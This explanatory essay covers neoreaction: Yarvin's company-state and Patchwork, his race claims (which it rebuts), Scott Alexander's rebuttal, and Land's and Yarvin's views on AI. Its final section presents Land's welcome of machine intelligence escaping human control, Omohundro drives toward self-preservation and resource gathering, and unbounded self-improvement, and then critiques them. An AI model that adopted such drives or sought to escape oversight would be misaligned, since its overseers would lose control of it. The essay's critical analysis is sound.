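# Neoreaction (the Dark Enlightenment): Curtis Yarvin, Nick Land and the tech right on government and AI

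## What neoreaction proposes: the state as a company

Neoreaction (NRx), also known as the Dark Enlightenment, is a current of political thought that grew up on blogs in the late 2000s. Its writers reject democracy and equality as political ideals. The best-known version would replace democracy with a state that works like a company. Shareholders would own the country, an executive would run it without a parliament or a binding constitution, and residents would be customers who could leave if they disliked the service.

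Curtis Yarvin (born 1973) is an American programmer who began the networking project Urbit in 2002 and wrote the blog *Unqualified Reservations* from 2007 to 2014 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He opened it with "A Formalist Manifesto", described his ideal world in the "Patchwork" series of 2008, and since 2020 has written a newsletter, *Gray Mirror*, under his own name. Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. He is the chief theorist of accelerationism, the view that capitalism's technological process should go faster. His version gives no weight to human survival. His essay "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) explained the ideas in Yarvin's blog and gave neoreaction its second name. Yarvin and Land first met in February 2026.

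### The Cathedral

Yarvin started out as a libertarian, and his quarrel with democracy began as a libertarian's quarrel: the state grows whoever wins the election. Writers such as the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle, according to Commonweal, then convinced him that the freedom libertarians want could never coexist with a democratic society. In *The Dark Enlightenment* Land gives the economic half of the case, which he takes from the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. A king regards the country as his property and has some reason to preserve its value. An elected politician is a temporary caretaker who owns only the current use of it, so he spends what he can before his rivals take over. (The evidence on growth points the other way. Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors estimated in 2019 that countries which become democracies end up about 20 percent richer per head, after 25 years,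 than they would otherwise have been.)

Because elections work so badly, Yarvin argues, the real decisions must be made by what he calls the Cathedral, meaning the universities and the press, with the Ivy League and the *New York Times* at the top. He describes it in the 2008 series, which Cave Complex reprinted in *Patchwork, A Reader*. In his account, professors establish what counts as expert opinion and journalists pass it on, without anyone giving orders. Voters who trust both elect politicians who leave policy to the experts, and the universities train the next experts. Yarvin uses the word populists for voters who want the government to follow their own common sense. They can win the presidency, but the president still cannot fire a State Department official who is working against him.

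The loop explains how opinion travels, but not why the people inside it agree. Yarvin has two explanations. The first is common descent. In passages that Land quotes, he traces modern progressivism back through the Unitarians to the English Puritans and calls it a Christian sect without a god. The second, from later essays, is selection. An idea that gives educated people something important to do, he argues, spreads among them faster than the idea that they should leave matters alone, so thousands of professors and editors drift in the same direction without conferring.

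Parts of this are true. American professors and journalists do lean left, and civil servants do have job protection. The claim that their opinion rules is harder to test, because it is unclear what Yarvin would accept as a counterexample. He wrote in 2008 that populists sometimes win a little but "in the end they always lose". In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, against the prevailing opinion of elite universities and the *Times* editorial page, because presidents and senators had spent decades appointing justices to do it. That looks like a large populist victory. Yarvin could reply that it was small or temporary, but then there is no date by which the claim could be shown false. He also concedes in the *Patchwork* series that a president with 51 senators can defeat every other civilian institution by packing the Court. If so, the Cathedral's power depends on persuading voters,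 as in ordinary democratic politics.

Yarvin's own career raises the same difficulty. If universities shunned him, that would count as the Cathedral suppressing dissent. But some Harvard undergraduates want to hear him, and The Hedgehog Review's *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* notes that his popularity can also serve as proof, since it suggests that the gatekeepers had stifled thought and created a hunger for reactionary alternatives. If both obscurity and fame would count in the theory's favour, neither is evidence for it.

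Neoreactionaries' main accusation against the Cathedral is that it enforces what they consider a false belief in human equality, and their claims about race are part of this accusation. Yarvin has argued that white people have inherently higher IQs than Black people and suggested that some races are more suited to slavery than others. Land has written of "hyper-racism", a future in which selective mating and genetic engineering divide humanity more deeply than present racial categories do.

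The science does not support inferring an inherited racial ranking from test scores. Intelligence test scores are substantially heritable among individuals in the populations that psychologists have studied most, but heritability within a group does not show what causes a difference between groups. If a farmer sows the same mixed seed in rich soil and in poor soil, genes will account for much of the variation in height within each plot, but the soil will account for all of the average difference between the plots. Average scores in many countries rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain, and William Dickens and James Flynn estimated that Black Americans gained four to seven points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002. Genetic predictors of educational success do not settle the question either, because researchers built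 them mostly from people of European ancestry, and they predict poorly in other populations and pick up differences in environment as well as biology. The claim that a group average gives anyone a right to rule or own another person is a moral one, which test scores cannot establish.

### From formalism to the joint-stock state

Yarvin believes that real power in a democracy is hidden, and he proposes formalism, his name for turning actual power into explicit, tradable legal ownership. His argument in *A formalist manifesto* (2007), which he wrote as Moldbug, starts from violence. emptywheel's critical summary, *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025), identifies his key move as treating violence as an engineering problem, to which moral appeals are irrelevant. He argues that pacifism does not stop violence, and that sharing everything equally would require taking things from people who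 would resist. He thinks violence comes from conflict combined with uncertainty about who will win. He would therefore find out who already controls what and give each of them clear title to it, whether or not they deserve it, so that nothing is left to fight over.

Applied to a government, this means a buyout. Land describes mapping out all lobbying and political favours, estimating what each privilege is worth, and issuing shares in the state to match. Yarvin gives the more sympathetic example of the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research and had a budget of about $30 billion a year when he wrote. He proposes giving the institutes shares or bonds that yield that amount each year, so that they can carry on without having to plead with Congress. A pensioner would likewise swap her Social Security entitlement for securities.

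However, much power cannot be permanently exchanged for shares. A newspaper, for example, has influence because people believe it. If its owners received shares in the state as compensation for losing that influence, readers would still believe the newspaper. Valuing the shares each party should receive would also start a fight, because everyone with a claim would have reason to exaggerate it, and formalism was meant to end such fights.

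Yarvin calls the resulting system neocameralism, after the administrative doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia. In the version Land quotes, each share carries one vote and a fixed fraction of the state's profit, and the shareholders elect a board that hires and fires the managers. In "Patchwork", Yarvin removes the board because he sees it as one more place where things can go wrong. A single executive, the Delegate, remains, and a majority of shareholders can dismiss the Delegate at any time for any reason. Until they do, the Delegate has total power and can suspend any agreement with the residents. Yarvin prefers that residents hold no shares, since they might vote themselves benefits at the other owners' expense.

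Yarvin expects such a ruler to behave well because the company's capital is its land, and land is worth more where people want to live. He suggests funding the state with a tax on property that owners value themselves, provided they must sell to anyone who offers that price. He expects the company to run honest courts because they raise property values. It would watch everyone all the time (he wants genetic records, iris scans and tracking in all public places) but would not care what anyone thinks, because it would face no elections. He admits that nobody can enforce the company's promises. He relies instead on the ruler's financial interest, citing South Korea and North Korea to argue that a ruler who enslaves the population ends up with much less valuable real estate.

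One economic objection applies even if the ruler is perfectly rational. Econlib (2009) likened Yarvin's scheme to Edward Stringham's idea of profit-seeking proprietary communities, and relayed a criticism by the economist Pete Leeson based on how a monopoly proprietor maximises profit. The standard result is that a monopolist charges above cost, as much as customers will bear. Good service and high extraction are compatible, and the profit motive alone does not favour one over the other. Yarvin also passes over a second lesson of the Korean example. The Kim family has ruled an impoverished country since the 1940s, which suggests that low returns do not remove a bad ruler unless the owners have the power to do so.

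Shareholders in an ordinary company can remove a chief executive because courts and police will enforce their decision. A sovereign company has no court above it, and Yarvin insists that no sovereign can be subject to law. He therefore proposes to enforce the shareholders' control through electronic locks on every weapon. A weapon will not fire without a valid authorisation, which passes down a chain of command from a master key. The shareholders hold that key jointly through secret sharing, a technique that the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979. In its simplest form, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each participant receives one other point on the line. Any two participants can draw the line and find the secret, but one alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Curves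 of higher degree require more participants, so the threshold can be set at a majority. The shareholders must regularly use the key to renew the Delegate's authority. If the Delegate rebels, they withhold renewal and authorise a successor, and only the troops who remain loyal have guns that work. Yarvin allows two or three days for the old Delegate's capture and execution.

The mathematics is sound, but it protects only the key, and a coup would target the rest of the system. The Delegate commands the people who make the locks, write their software and run the network that carries the authorisations. Soldiers have physical custody of the weapons and, given time, can remove a lock or buy a rifle without one. Anonymity protects shareholders from threats only while the Delegate's security service, which monitors everybody, fails to identify them. The key does not protect shareholders from one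 another either. A majority could vote to cancel the minority's shares, and the minority would have nobody to sue. Yarvin's scheme still depends on loyalty, though that of technicians rather than officers, which may be an improvement.

Yarvin admits that nobody has ever tried the full design. The nearest equivalents he offers are Frederick's Prussia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai, none of which has had tradable voting shares. Singapore also holds elections, and colonial Hong Kong answered to the government in London. The English East India Company is a closer match. It had shareholders and an army, and from 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal, including during the famine of 1770. Yarvin sets chartered companies aside because each had a sovereign over it. Parliament eventually restrained the East India Company, which it began to regulate in 1773, but Yarvin's design has no authority above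 the company that could do this.

### Residents who do not pay

A company that owns a city has to decide what to do with people who cost more than they bring in. Yarvin raises this problem himself, using the example of San Francisco run by a company called Friscorp. Anyone who cannot earn a living, has no guardian and is unwanted elsewhere becomes a "ward". He first suggests turning the wards into biodiesel for the city's buses, then immediately says he is joking. He defines the real task as finding "a humane alternative to genocide" and proposes permanent solitary confinement in a sealed cell, with a virtual-reality headset to keep the prisoner from going mad. The wards might do manual work by remote control.

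It is fair to ask how seriously to take this. The editors of the site that archives Moldbug's *Unqualified Reservations* advise readers not to take everything literally and, borrowing his phrase, to add "your own salt". Yarvin also thinks the cells are unlikely to be used, because charities would take the wards first. But the problem he jokes about is part of the design. He rightly says that a plan with no place for large numbers of unprofitable people is "simply inconsistent with reality".

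Yarvin lists three safeguards for the poor. A company that killed them would damage its reputation; private donors would look after them, gaining a parent's legal authority over them in return; and the founders could assign some of the state's shares to charities from the start. Yarvin considers the shares the strongest protection. They are also the hardest to fit with the rest of his theory, which depends on all owners wanting profit, because charities have other aims. Charities with enough votes could steer the state toward welfare, which would bring politics back, while the other owners could outvote charities with too few. In both cases, the wards have no rights that anyone is obliged to respect.

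### Patchwork, and leaving instead of voting

The last restraint on the company is competition for residents. Yarvin imagines a world, which he calls Patchwork, divided into tens or even hundreds of thousands of small company-states. He describes it as all "exit" and no "voice". The economist Albert Hirschman used these terms in 1970 for two responses to a failing organisation, leaving it (exit) or staying and trying to change it (voice). Land makes this idea the centre of his essay and summarises the programme as "No voice, free exit." He equates voice with democracy and argues that more of it only produces more politics. He also quotes the investor Peter Thiel's 2009 remark that freedom and democracy are no longer compatible.

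The harder it is to leave a state, the less the option of leaving protects its residents. Suppose a resident earns 100 a year. A rival state takes 20 and offers equal services, but moving there would cost the resident the equivalent of 15 a year in lost contacts, a worse job and distance from family. Moving leaves 100 − 20 − 15 = 65. If the present ruler takes *T*, staying leaves 100 − *T*, so the resident stays as long as *T* is no more than 35. The ruler can therefore take 15 more than the rival without losing anybody in this position. If the rival follows the same reasoning with its own residents and raises its charge to 35, for newcomers as well, the present ruler's limit rises to 50.

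This limit on the ruler works only if residents can leave, which they can't do if the ruler closes the border or no other state will admit them. Yarvin's contract promises departure only to another state "that will accept the emigrant". The people least likely to find one are the old, the sick and the unskilled, who are also the wards described earlier in his plan. Yarvin argues that a state that broke its promise and closed the border would lose its tourists, its immigrants and its good name. That should deter a prosperous state, but it would have much less effect on one that people were already deserting. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because millions of people had already left.

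Hirschman did not think exit could replace voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and managers then don't hear the complaints that would have helped them see what was wrong. Yarvin himself warns that a patchwork could merge into one state or come to be dominated by its strongest member. Companies in concentrated markets often try to merge or fix prices, and sovereign companies would have no competition authority to stop them.

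### RAGE and the monarch

Yarvin calls Patchwork "a new operating system for the world" and wants to reboot the present one. In *Reactionary Bricolage* (2026), James Rosenberg, a doctoral candidate in sociology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, takes this vocabulary seriously. He finds Yarvin's novelty in his combination of older anti-democratic social theory with a computational understanding of society. That reading explains why Yarvin treats stability as a security problem with a technical fix, and why he has so little patience with reform, since fixing faulty code requires no negotiation. The analogy is limited, however, because a processor executes whatever instruction it receives, whereas an official or a soldier has to decide to obey. The weapon locks are an attempt to make the soldier more like the processor. In *A theorist of American authoritarianism* (2026), an essay for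 the magazine Eurozine, Rosenberg asks whether Yarvin's mixture of ideas reflects chaos more than the order he wants.

The slogan for the reboot is RAGE, "Retire All Government Employees", which Yarvin promoted in a 2012 talk and politicians later took up. The Bulwark, in *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings*, traces it to his claim that nine in ten civil servants would accept retirement on full pay if offered it tomorrow. The idea follows from his account of the Cathedral. If permanent officials defeat every elected government, replacing a few at the top achieves nothing, so they must all go at once, and paying them to leave is easier than fighting them. Yarvin may be right about how many would accept, but the problem is that nobody would remain who knows how to run the pension system or air traffic control. In 2003 the American occupation of Iraq dissolved the army and dismissed senior members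 of the ruling party from public jobs. Ministries lost the people who ran them, and many of the dismissed soldiers joined the insurgency. Full pay would have reduced the anger, but the ministries would still have lost their expertise.

In *Gray Mirror*, Yarvin shifts his focus from shareholders to a monarch, or "national CEO", who would take full control of the American state. The Substack writer vincentl3 points to a critique of this shift in his concepts since the Moldbug years. In *The Reactionary Temptation* (2017), Andrew Sullivan described similar thinking among some conservative intellectuals, who had concluded that a Caesar was coming anyway and should be theirs. Yarvin went further, Sullivan wrote, because he explicitly sought regime change. An early version of the plan appears in "Patchwork", where Yarvin imagines a candidate who openly promises to suspend all other institutions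 and rule as a dictator. If she won, he thought, Washington would obey her as it had obeyed Franklin Roosevelt.

Roosevelt is still Yarvin's main precedent. Yarvin told the *New York Times* in January 2025 that Roosevelt in effect demanded absolute power from Congress in his first inaugural address, and then took it. Roosevelt did say in the address that he might ask Congress for broad emergency powers. But the Supreme Court struck down the centrepiece of his industrial policy in 1935 and his farm programme in 1936, and the Senate, which his own party controlled, blocked his attempt to enlarge the Court in 1937.

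A Caesar who succeeded in taking power would still not have created the company-state. In 2008 Yarvin admitted that he was "ducking as usual the problem of getting from here to there", and a monarch solves only half of that problem. Neocameralism needs an executive whom the owners can dismiss by withholding the key to the army's weapons. A ruler who had just overcome Congress, the courts and the civil service would have very little reason to give anonymous shareholders that control.

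## Growth near the rationalist community, and Scott Alexander's rebuttal

Yarvin met the future rationalist community on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shared from 2006. He commented there often in 2007 and 2008 under the name Mencius. Hanson linked to his posts, and in 2010 the two publicly debated futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters choose a society's goals and betting markets choose the policies. By then Yudkowsky had moved his essays to LessWrong, a new site about how to reason better. Many of Yarvin's readers went there too.

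Yarvin remembers it differently. In the 2022 Gray Mirror post *Do not punch rationalists*, he says that he "never hung out in any part of the rationalist blogosphere". That is wrong if Overcoming Bias counts, and it seems it should, since LessWrong grew out of it. His claim is more defensible if he means that he never shared the rationalists' outlook. On his own blog he mocked Bayesian reasoning, the method of revising beliefs by probability that LessWrong users prize. He claimed that if a trickster draws balls from an urn, puts back every red one and shows you only the blue, a Bayesian will decide that the urn is full of blue balls. A LessWrong reader correctly replied that a Bayesian would learn about the trickster and nothing about the urn. If the trickster always shows blue, a blue ball is equally likely whether the urn is mostly red or mostly blue, so seeing one should not change your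 estimate of the urn's contents.

Michael Anissimov had a closer connection, having been media director of Yudkowsky's research institute before he started a neoreactionary blog, More Right, whose name plays on LessWrong. He preferred a traditional monarchy with an aristocracy to Yarvin's company-state. When TechCrunch wrote about the movement in November 2013, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that More Right was not an offshoot of LessWrong and that his own community explicitly supported the Enlightenment.

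Few LessWrong readers accepted the label. By Yudkowsky's count, 30 of the 1,195 people who answered the site's 2012 survey (2.5 percent) called themselves reactionary or "Moldbuggian". He attributed even that number to readers who had followed Yarvin from Overcoming Bias. The respondents were volunteers, and *2012 Survey Results* warns that they were only a small sample of the people who could fairly call themselves members. In *2014 Survey Results*, which had 1,503 respondents, about 92 percent described their politics as social democratic, liberal or libertarian, though a neoreactionary could have chosen libertarian. When LessWrong users argued in 2012 about how loud the Moldbuggians were, one could recall only two loud ones.

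Most of the movement was active elsewhere, on a few dozen blogs that linked to one another. Radish published long essays based on old books, and Social Matter ran regular commentary under the Hestia Society, a group that tried to organise neoreaction.

### The case and the rebuttal

The most detailed reply came from inside the rationalist community, from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020 and now writes Astral Codex Ten. In March 2013 he published "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell", which argues for neoreaction as a believer would. The essay argues, among other things, that Western society has moved left for centuries, from the divine right of kings to the New Deal and the civil rights movement, so critics who demand the next step left are praised for their courage, while critics who want to reverse course get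 into real trouble. Isegoria, a blog that followed the movement, judged that the essay passed the "ideological Turing test", meaning that Alexander had stated his opponents' view well enough to pass for one of them.

Alexander did not share these views. Four days later, in *We Wrestle Not With Flesh And Blood, But Against Powers And Principalities* (2013), he argued that technology causes the largest political changes, as when farming turned egalitarian bands into Bronze Age monarchies. In October he published *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, about 30,000 words long, which mainly rebuts claims by Anissimov and Yarvin.

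Anissimov had written that society was in severe decline, citing evidence that included crime, suicide, debt and unhappiness. Before checking the evidence, Alexander reasoned that if progressivism has been spreading across the West since the French Revolution, the damage should be visible over many decades and in more than one country. He found that the American suicide rate fell by about 20 percent between 1960 and 2002, and that Britain's peaked in 1905. Happiness rose in 19 of the 26 countries with long records. He used murder to measure crime because police learn of most murders and the definition hardly changes. Victorian England had between one and two murders a year per 100,000 people, compared with 1.2 in Britain in 2013.

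The murder figures support Alexander's case less than he claimed. He called the modern rate lower than the Victorian average, but the history he quotes has the rate falling to about 1 per 100,000 by the end of the 1880s and lower still after 1900. Surgeons also save many stabbing victims who would have died in 1880, so a similar murder rate today could mean more violence. On the other hand, the Victorians missed many infanticides, and the figures do rule out a modern murder rate many times the Victorian one. On suicide, later American data weaken his argument. He blamed the recession for a recent rise, but the rate kept climbing long after the recession ended, from 10.4 per 100,000 in 2000 to 14.2 in 2018. By his own standard, though, data from one country isn't enough, and the World Health Organization estimates that the global rate fell by about a third between 2000 and 2019.

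The neoreactionary blogger Foseti, whom Isegoria quoted that October, objected that he had never read any reactionary who thought everything was getting worse. He argued that technology improves while nearly everything else decays. Anissimov's list comes quite close to saying that everything is getting worse, and the figures on murder and happiness also bear on Foseti's narrower claim, since neither is technology. Still, in March 2014 Alexander added a note to the FAQ saying that he no longer endorsed all of it, that the section on decline was weaker than it should be, and that he had been wrong to treat every reactionary as agreeing with Anissimov.

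Neoreactionaries also claim that a monarch is secure and so doesn't need to buy supporters or terrorise opponents. Yarvin's example was Elizabeth I, whose legitimacy nobody could remove except by killing her. Alexander replied that this gave her rivals a reason to kill her. He counted six rebellions in two generations of her family, and noted that only about thirty of eighty-four Roman emperors died of anything like natural causes. The American presidency, he wrote, had changed hands forty-three times without a violent dispute.

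That comparison uses the United States, the democracy most favorable to Alexander's case. He sets the Civil War aside as a regional secession, but Southern states began to secede because Abraham Lincoln had won an election, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying another. Evidence from more countries is mixed. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that poor democracies often collapsed between 1950 and 1990, but no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 did. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 42 European monarchies from 1000 to 1800 and found that rulers kept their thrones longer where the eldest son inherited. So Yarvin has a point about hereditary kings compared with other autocrats. But their advantage seems to come from everyone knowing who will rule next, and Alexander's explanation of why democracies are stable also starts from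 clear succession, since an election is a clear procedure that people can repeat.

Anissimov's argument about violence depends on the term "demotist". He wrote that kings very rarely murder their own people in large numbers, whereas demotist rulers do. Yarvin defines demotism as rule in the name of the people, which puts Stalin and Hitler in the same class as the prime minister of Canada. Alexander compares this to proving that mice are bigger than bears by inventing a category for grey animals with large ears, which includes both mice and elephants, and pointing to the elephants. He then lists mass deaths under monarchs. William the Conqueror killed perhaps 100,000 people in northern England in 1069–70, about 5 percent of England's population. The first Qin emperor killed around a million of his twenty million subjects. Between two and fifteen million people died in the Congo under Leopold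 II of Belgium.

A list like this cannot give a rate of killing per year of monarchy, and the older tolls are guesses, but it is enough to refute "very rarely". Elected governments have also killed on a large scale. Later in the FAQ, Alexander gives 220,000 deaths for the Philippine–American War and at least 500,000 for the Algerian war of independence, both fought by elected governments. The Congo is the most useful case because it resembled Yarvin's design more than any medieval kingdom did. Leopold held it personally, ran it for profit and had overwhelming force. Yarvin could answer that Leopold had no shareholders to dismiss him, but the killing was making money, so it is not clear why shareholders would have wanted to. An outcry in Belgium forced Leopold to hand the colony to parliament in 1908, so his rule ended through voice, in Hirschman's sense, after exit had not ended it.

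Land had borrowed Hoppe's idea that owners think further ahead than politicians. Alexander answered that the average chief executive stays 6.8 years, less than a two-term president, and that the distant future barely affects share prices. He wrote that at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, everything more than thirty years away makes up only 4 percent of a share's price. The figure is actually 1/1.1³⁰, or 5.7 percent, if profits stay level, and (1.03/1.1)³⁰, or about 14 percent, if they grow by 3 percent a year. Owners may therefore look further ahead than Alexander allowed, but even with that growth, about 86 percent of the price depends on the next thirty years.

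To test Yarvin's theory of the Cathedral, Alexander collected 34 questions that pollsters had asked Americans repeatedly. Opinion had moved left on 19 and right on 13, with an average shift of three points to the left. Without the questions about women and minorities, the average shift was one point to the right. He also looked up how the *New York Times* had covered homosexuality in the 1960s, and found that it had reported with alarm on the growing number of gay people in the city. The paper became more sympathetic after the gay rights movement had gained support. He argues that people become more liberal as they become richer, safer and more urban, a pattern found in World Values Survey data from some eighty countries. This explanation fits the timing better than Harvard's influence does, since the leftward drift began before Harvard was influential. Yarvin also claims that officials and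 experts make policy regardless of what the public thinks, which opinion polls cannot test.

### What became of it

Yarvin never wrote a full reply, which disappointed LessWrong readers. His blog went quiet in 2014 and the network around it shrank. boundary 2 observes that people have been declaring neoreaction dead since at least 2013. Alexander joined them ten years after his rebuttal. Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* calls the movement stillborn, a few hundred very online people playing at monarchy. Neoreactionaries had wanted competent elites to rule a gullible public, but in 2016 the American right chose a populist who ran against elites. Young people looking for an edgier conservatism went to the alt-right, which was funnier and required less reading. Alexander thinks the better ideas moved to more respectable causes, such as the campaign for charter cities, in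 which a country lets a company develop a small area but remains responsible for human rights there.

By May 2025 Alexander was writing about Yarvin again, because Yarvin was now urging Donald Trump to take more power. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* contrasts this with what Yarvin had written on his old blog as Moldbug. Moldbug had warned that right-wing populism was how reaction turns into Hitler. He told his followers to avoid elections, protest and even journalism, and to build alternative institutions that people would come to trust because they were always right. Only then should a candidate run, openly promising to abolish the constitution, and resign once the new regime was in place. Alexander drew sixteen such conditions from the old posts, including shareholders, a board that can fire the ruler and locks on the weapons, and judged that the Trump administration met none of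 them.

I wouldn't read much into the number.

Several of the conditions overlap, and a government could hardly meet one of them (that reactionary blogs attract no hostile attention). Yarvin had also imagined an elected dictator in 2008, so his views have changed less sharply than Alexander suggests. Alexander's stronger point concerns Yarvin's current argument that countries should have chief executives because companies do well under them. Moldbug wanted the board and the locks because a state, unlike a company, has no courts above it. Alexander says he hasn't seen Yarvin explain why they are no longer necessary. He thinks it possible, but less likely, that Yarvin instead supports Trump out of an old principle that a good reactionary backs whoever is in power.

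### What the contact means

In *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017), Elizabeth Sandifer argues that Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land are all self-taught system-builders who reason from first principles, with little regard for existing scholarship, until they arrive at something monstrous. She doesn't call Yudkowsky a neoreactionary. The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a 2010 LessWrong post about a future AI that might punish people who had failed to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it.

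This is a persuasive account of why neoreaction could find listeners on LessWrong, and some of the site's users said much the same. One wrote that LessWrong had a weakness for clever contrarians, and that neoreactionaries cited their presence there as proof that rational people agreed with them. The account is less useful for understanding what rationalists believed, because people can share a way of arguing and reach opposite conclusions, as Alexander and Anissimov did.

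*Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), from a personal blog, quotes Sandifer at length and goes further, accusing Alexander of helping far-right ideas along behind a show of intellectual seriousness. The FAQ gives this charge some support. On race, Alexander argues that black Americans would face unjust discrimination even if the claimed genetic differences in intelligence were real, but he does not dispute the claim itself. He has also said that he enjoyed Yarvin's old blog and thought parts of it good.

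The usual defence is that a writer can host an idea, and even find some of it interesting, without believing it. Matthew Yglesias defended Alexander in Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, after the *New York Times* profiled Slate Star Codex in 2021. The defence clearly succeeds on monarchy and the company-state, since Alexander spent most of 30,000 words attacking them, but it is weaker on race, for the reason just given. Nobody has measured whether the rebuttal won anyone over. Yudkowsky said that it persuaded him not to look into neoreaction any further. Alexander tentatively concluded in 2023 that it had not been worth writing, because the movement's supporters and enemies both assumed he must like neoreactionaries. The supporters filled his comments for years, and the enemies tried to get him cancelled.

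## What Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin say about AI

Most rationalists thought far more about AI than about monarchy, and many feared that nobody could control a machine much smarter than people. Neoreactionaries have no common position on this. Land expects machine intelligence to escape human control and welcomes it. Yarvin has argued that it cannot escape, and that people who study the danger should keep their grant money and go to the beach.

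### Capitalism as an early AI

Land developed his view in the 1990s, long before AI could hold a conversation. In the spring of 1994 he gave a talk called "Meltdown" at a philosophy conference in the English Midlands. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), most of the audience were worn out from a rave the night before. Land described the Earth as the captive of a "technocapital singularity" that began when Renaissance commerce and ocean navigation started to reinforce each other. He also helped found the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a small group at Warwick, though Spike Art Magazine notes that, according to the university's records, it never existed. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, describes the group's work as a mixture of post-structuralist theory, cyberpunk and rave culture, and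 mentions heavy amphetamine use.

Land's argument rests on what engineers call positive feedback. A factory owner who automates cheaply makes more profit than his rivals and spends some of it on better machines. His rivals must copy him or close. Better machines make it easier to design the next ones, so each round of investment raises the return on the next. Nobody has to plan this, because each firm can see from prices where new machines will earn the most. Land concludes that capitalism is already an early-stage artificial intelligence that uses people as parts until it can make better ones. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he calls the history of capitalism an invasion from the future.

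The name accelerationism came from a critic, Benjamin Noys, who applied it to French thinkers of the 1970s (Williams 2013, *Escape Velocities*). Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself, and these thinkers answered that one should break through the barrier by turning capitalism against itself. Land kept the idea of breaking through but gave up the hope that it would free anybody.

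Whether a loop like this grows without limit depends on its gain, the number *r* of further improvements of the same size that each improvement makes possible. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below one and has no limit otherwise. At *r* = 0.5, the total is only two improvements. Land assumes that the gain is high enough. American output per person has grown a great deal since 1870, but at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Researchers have been scarce, and they take decades to raise and train. If AI can do their work, a company can add more of them by copying software. So Land's loop is much more plausible for AI research than it was for capitalism in general.

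He also thinks nobody can direct the process. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he told Sobchak in 2025. But governments have directed it before. In February 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars, and the car makers built tanks and aircraft instead. A better version of Land's point is that this took a world war, and that a government today would also have to worry about firms in countries it does not control.

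### What a superintelligence would want

If capitalism is turning into a mind, its goals matter. Most people who worry about AI take their view of what such a mind would want from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of this skill could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might have making paperclips as its only final goal.

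In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post, Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. He starts from a point Bostrom accepts, that almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays alive, gathers resources, uses them efficiently and finds new ways of doing things. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these drives in 2008. Land goes further and writes, in a passage that Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes." His evidence is evolution, which in his view has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a useful means. Animals came to want food and sex because wanting them helped genes to spread. Land argues that intelligence improves all other means, so a mind that can rewrite itself will end up pursuing intelligence for its own sake.

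Pollack grants that human values may have begun as useful means. But he replies that if nature has no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own, and he sides "with the monkeys". This is a good answer, because a value's origin in evolution is no reason to give it up.

In another post, "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that nothing can become superintelligent without wanting to think, and that a mind which works on itself so thoroughly would not keep a silly goal. He points out that humans evolved to spread their genes but invented contraception. Yudkowsky uses the same example to argue that AI is dangerous, because an AI may not keep the goals its engineers choose either. The example supports Yudkowsky's argument better than Land's. It suggests that goals can drift, but people who use contraception have mostly not spent the time they save on becoming more intelligent.

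Bostrom's paper already contains the main reply, which is that a useful means need not become a final goal. An agent has a reason to protect its present goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. It also has a reason to seek intelligence, but only as long as intelligence helps it achieve those goals. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

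Land's machine and Bostrom's could still look the same for a very long time. Suppose a machine has 100 years to make as many paperclips as possible, and each year it spends improving itself doubles its later rate of production. If it improves itself for *t* years, its total output is proportional to 2ᵗ × (100 − *t*), which is greatest when 100 − *t* = 1/ln 2, or about 1.4 years. The machine should therefore improve itself for about 98.6 years and make paperclips for the remaining 1.4.

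Land could answer that the last stage never comes, because a machine that stops to make paperclips will lose to one that keeps improving. He argues this way in "Will-to-Think", where the practical question is who will win. This argument is better than the one about evolution, but it works only if the competition never ends. A machine that had beaten all its rivals could safely stop to make paperclips. Until then, it could copy whatever strategy a pure intelligence-seeker would use, with only a little extra effort to keep track of its original goal.

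The rest of "Will-to-Think" is about whether anyone should want this outcome. Rationalists had imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he knows what he would then do. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land argues that if Gandhi refuses, he trusts something above intelligence to guide him in doing right, and any reasoned defense of that choice would itself rely on intelligence. But Gandhi could look for a safer pill, or take a quarter of this one and see what happens. Using reason to decide also does not commit him to wanting whatever a cleverer successor would want.

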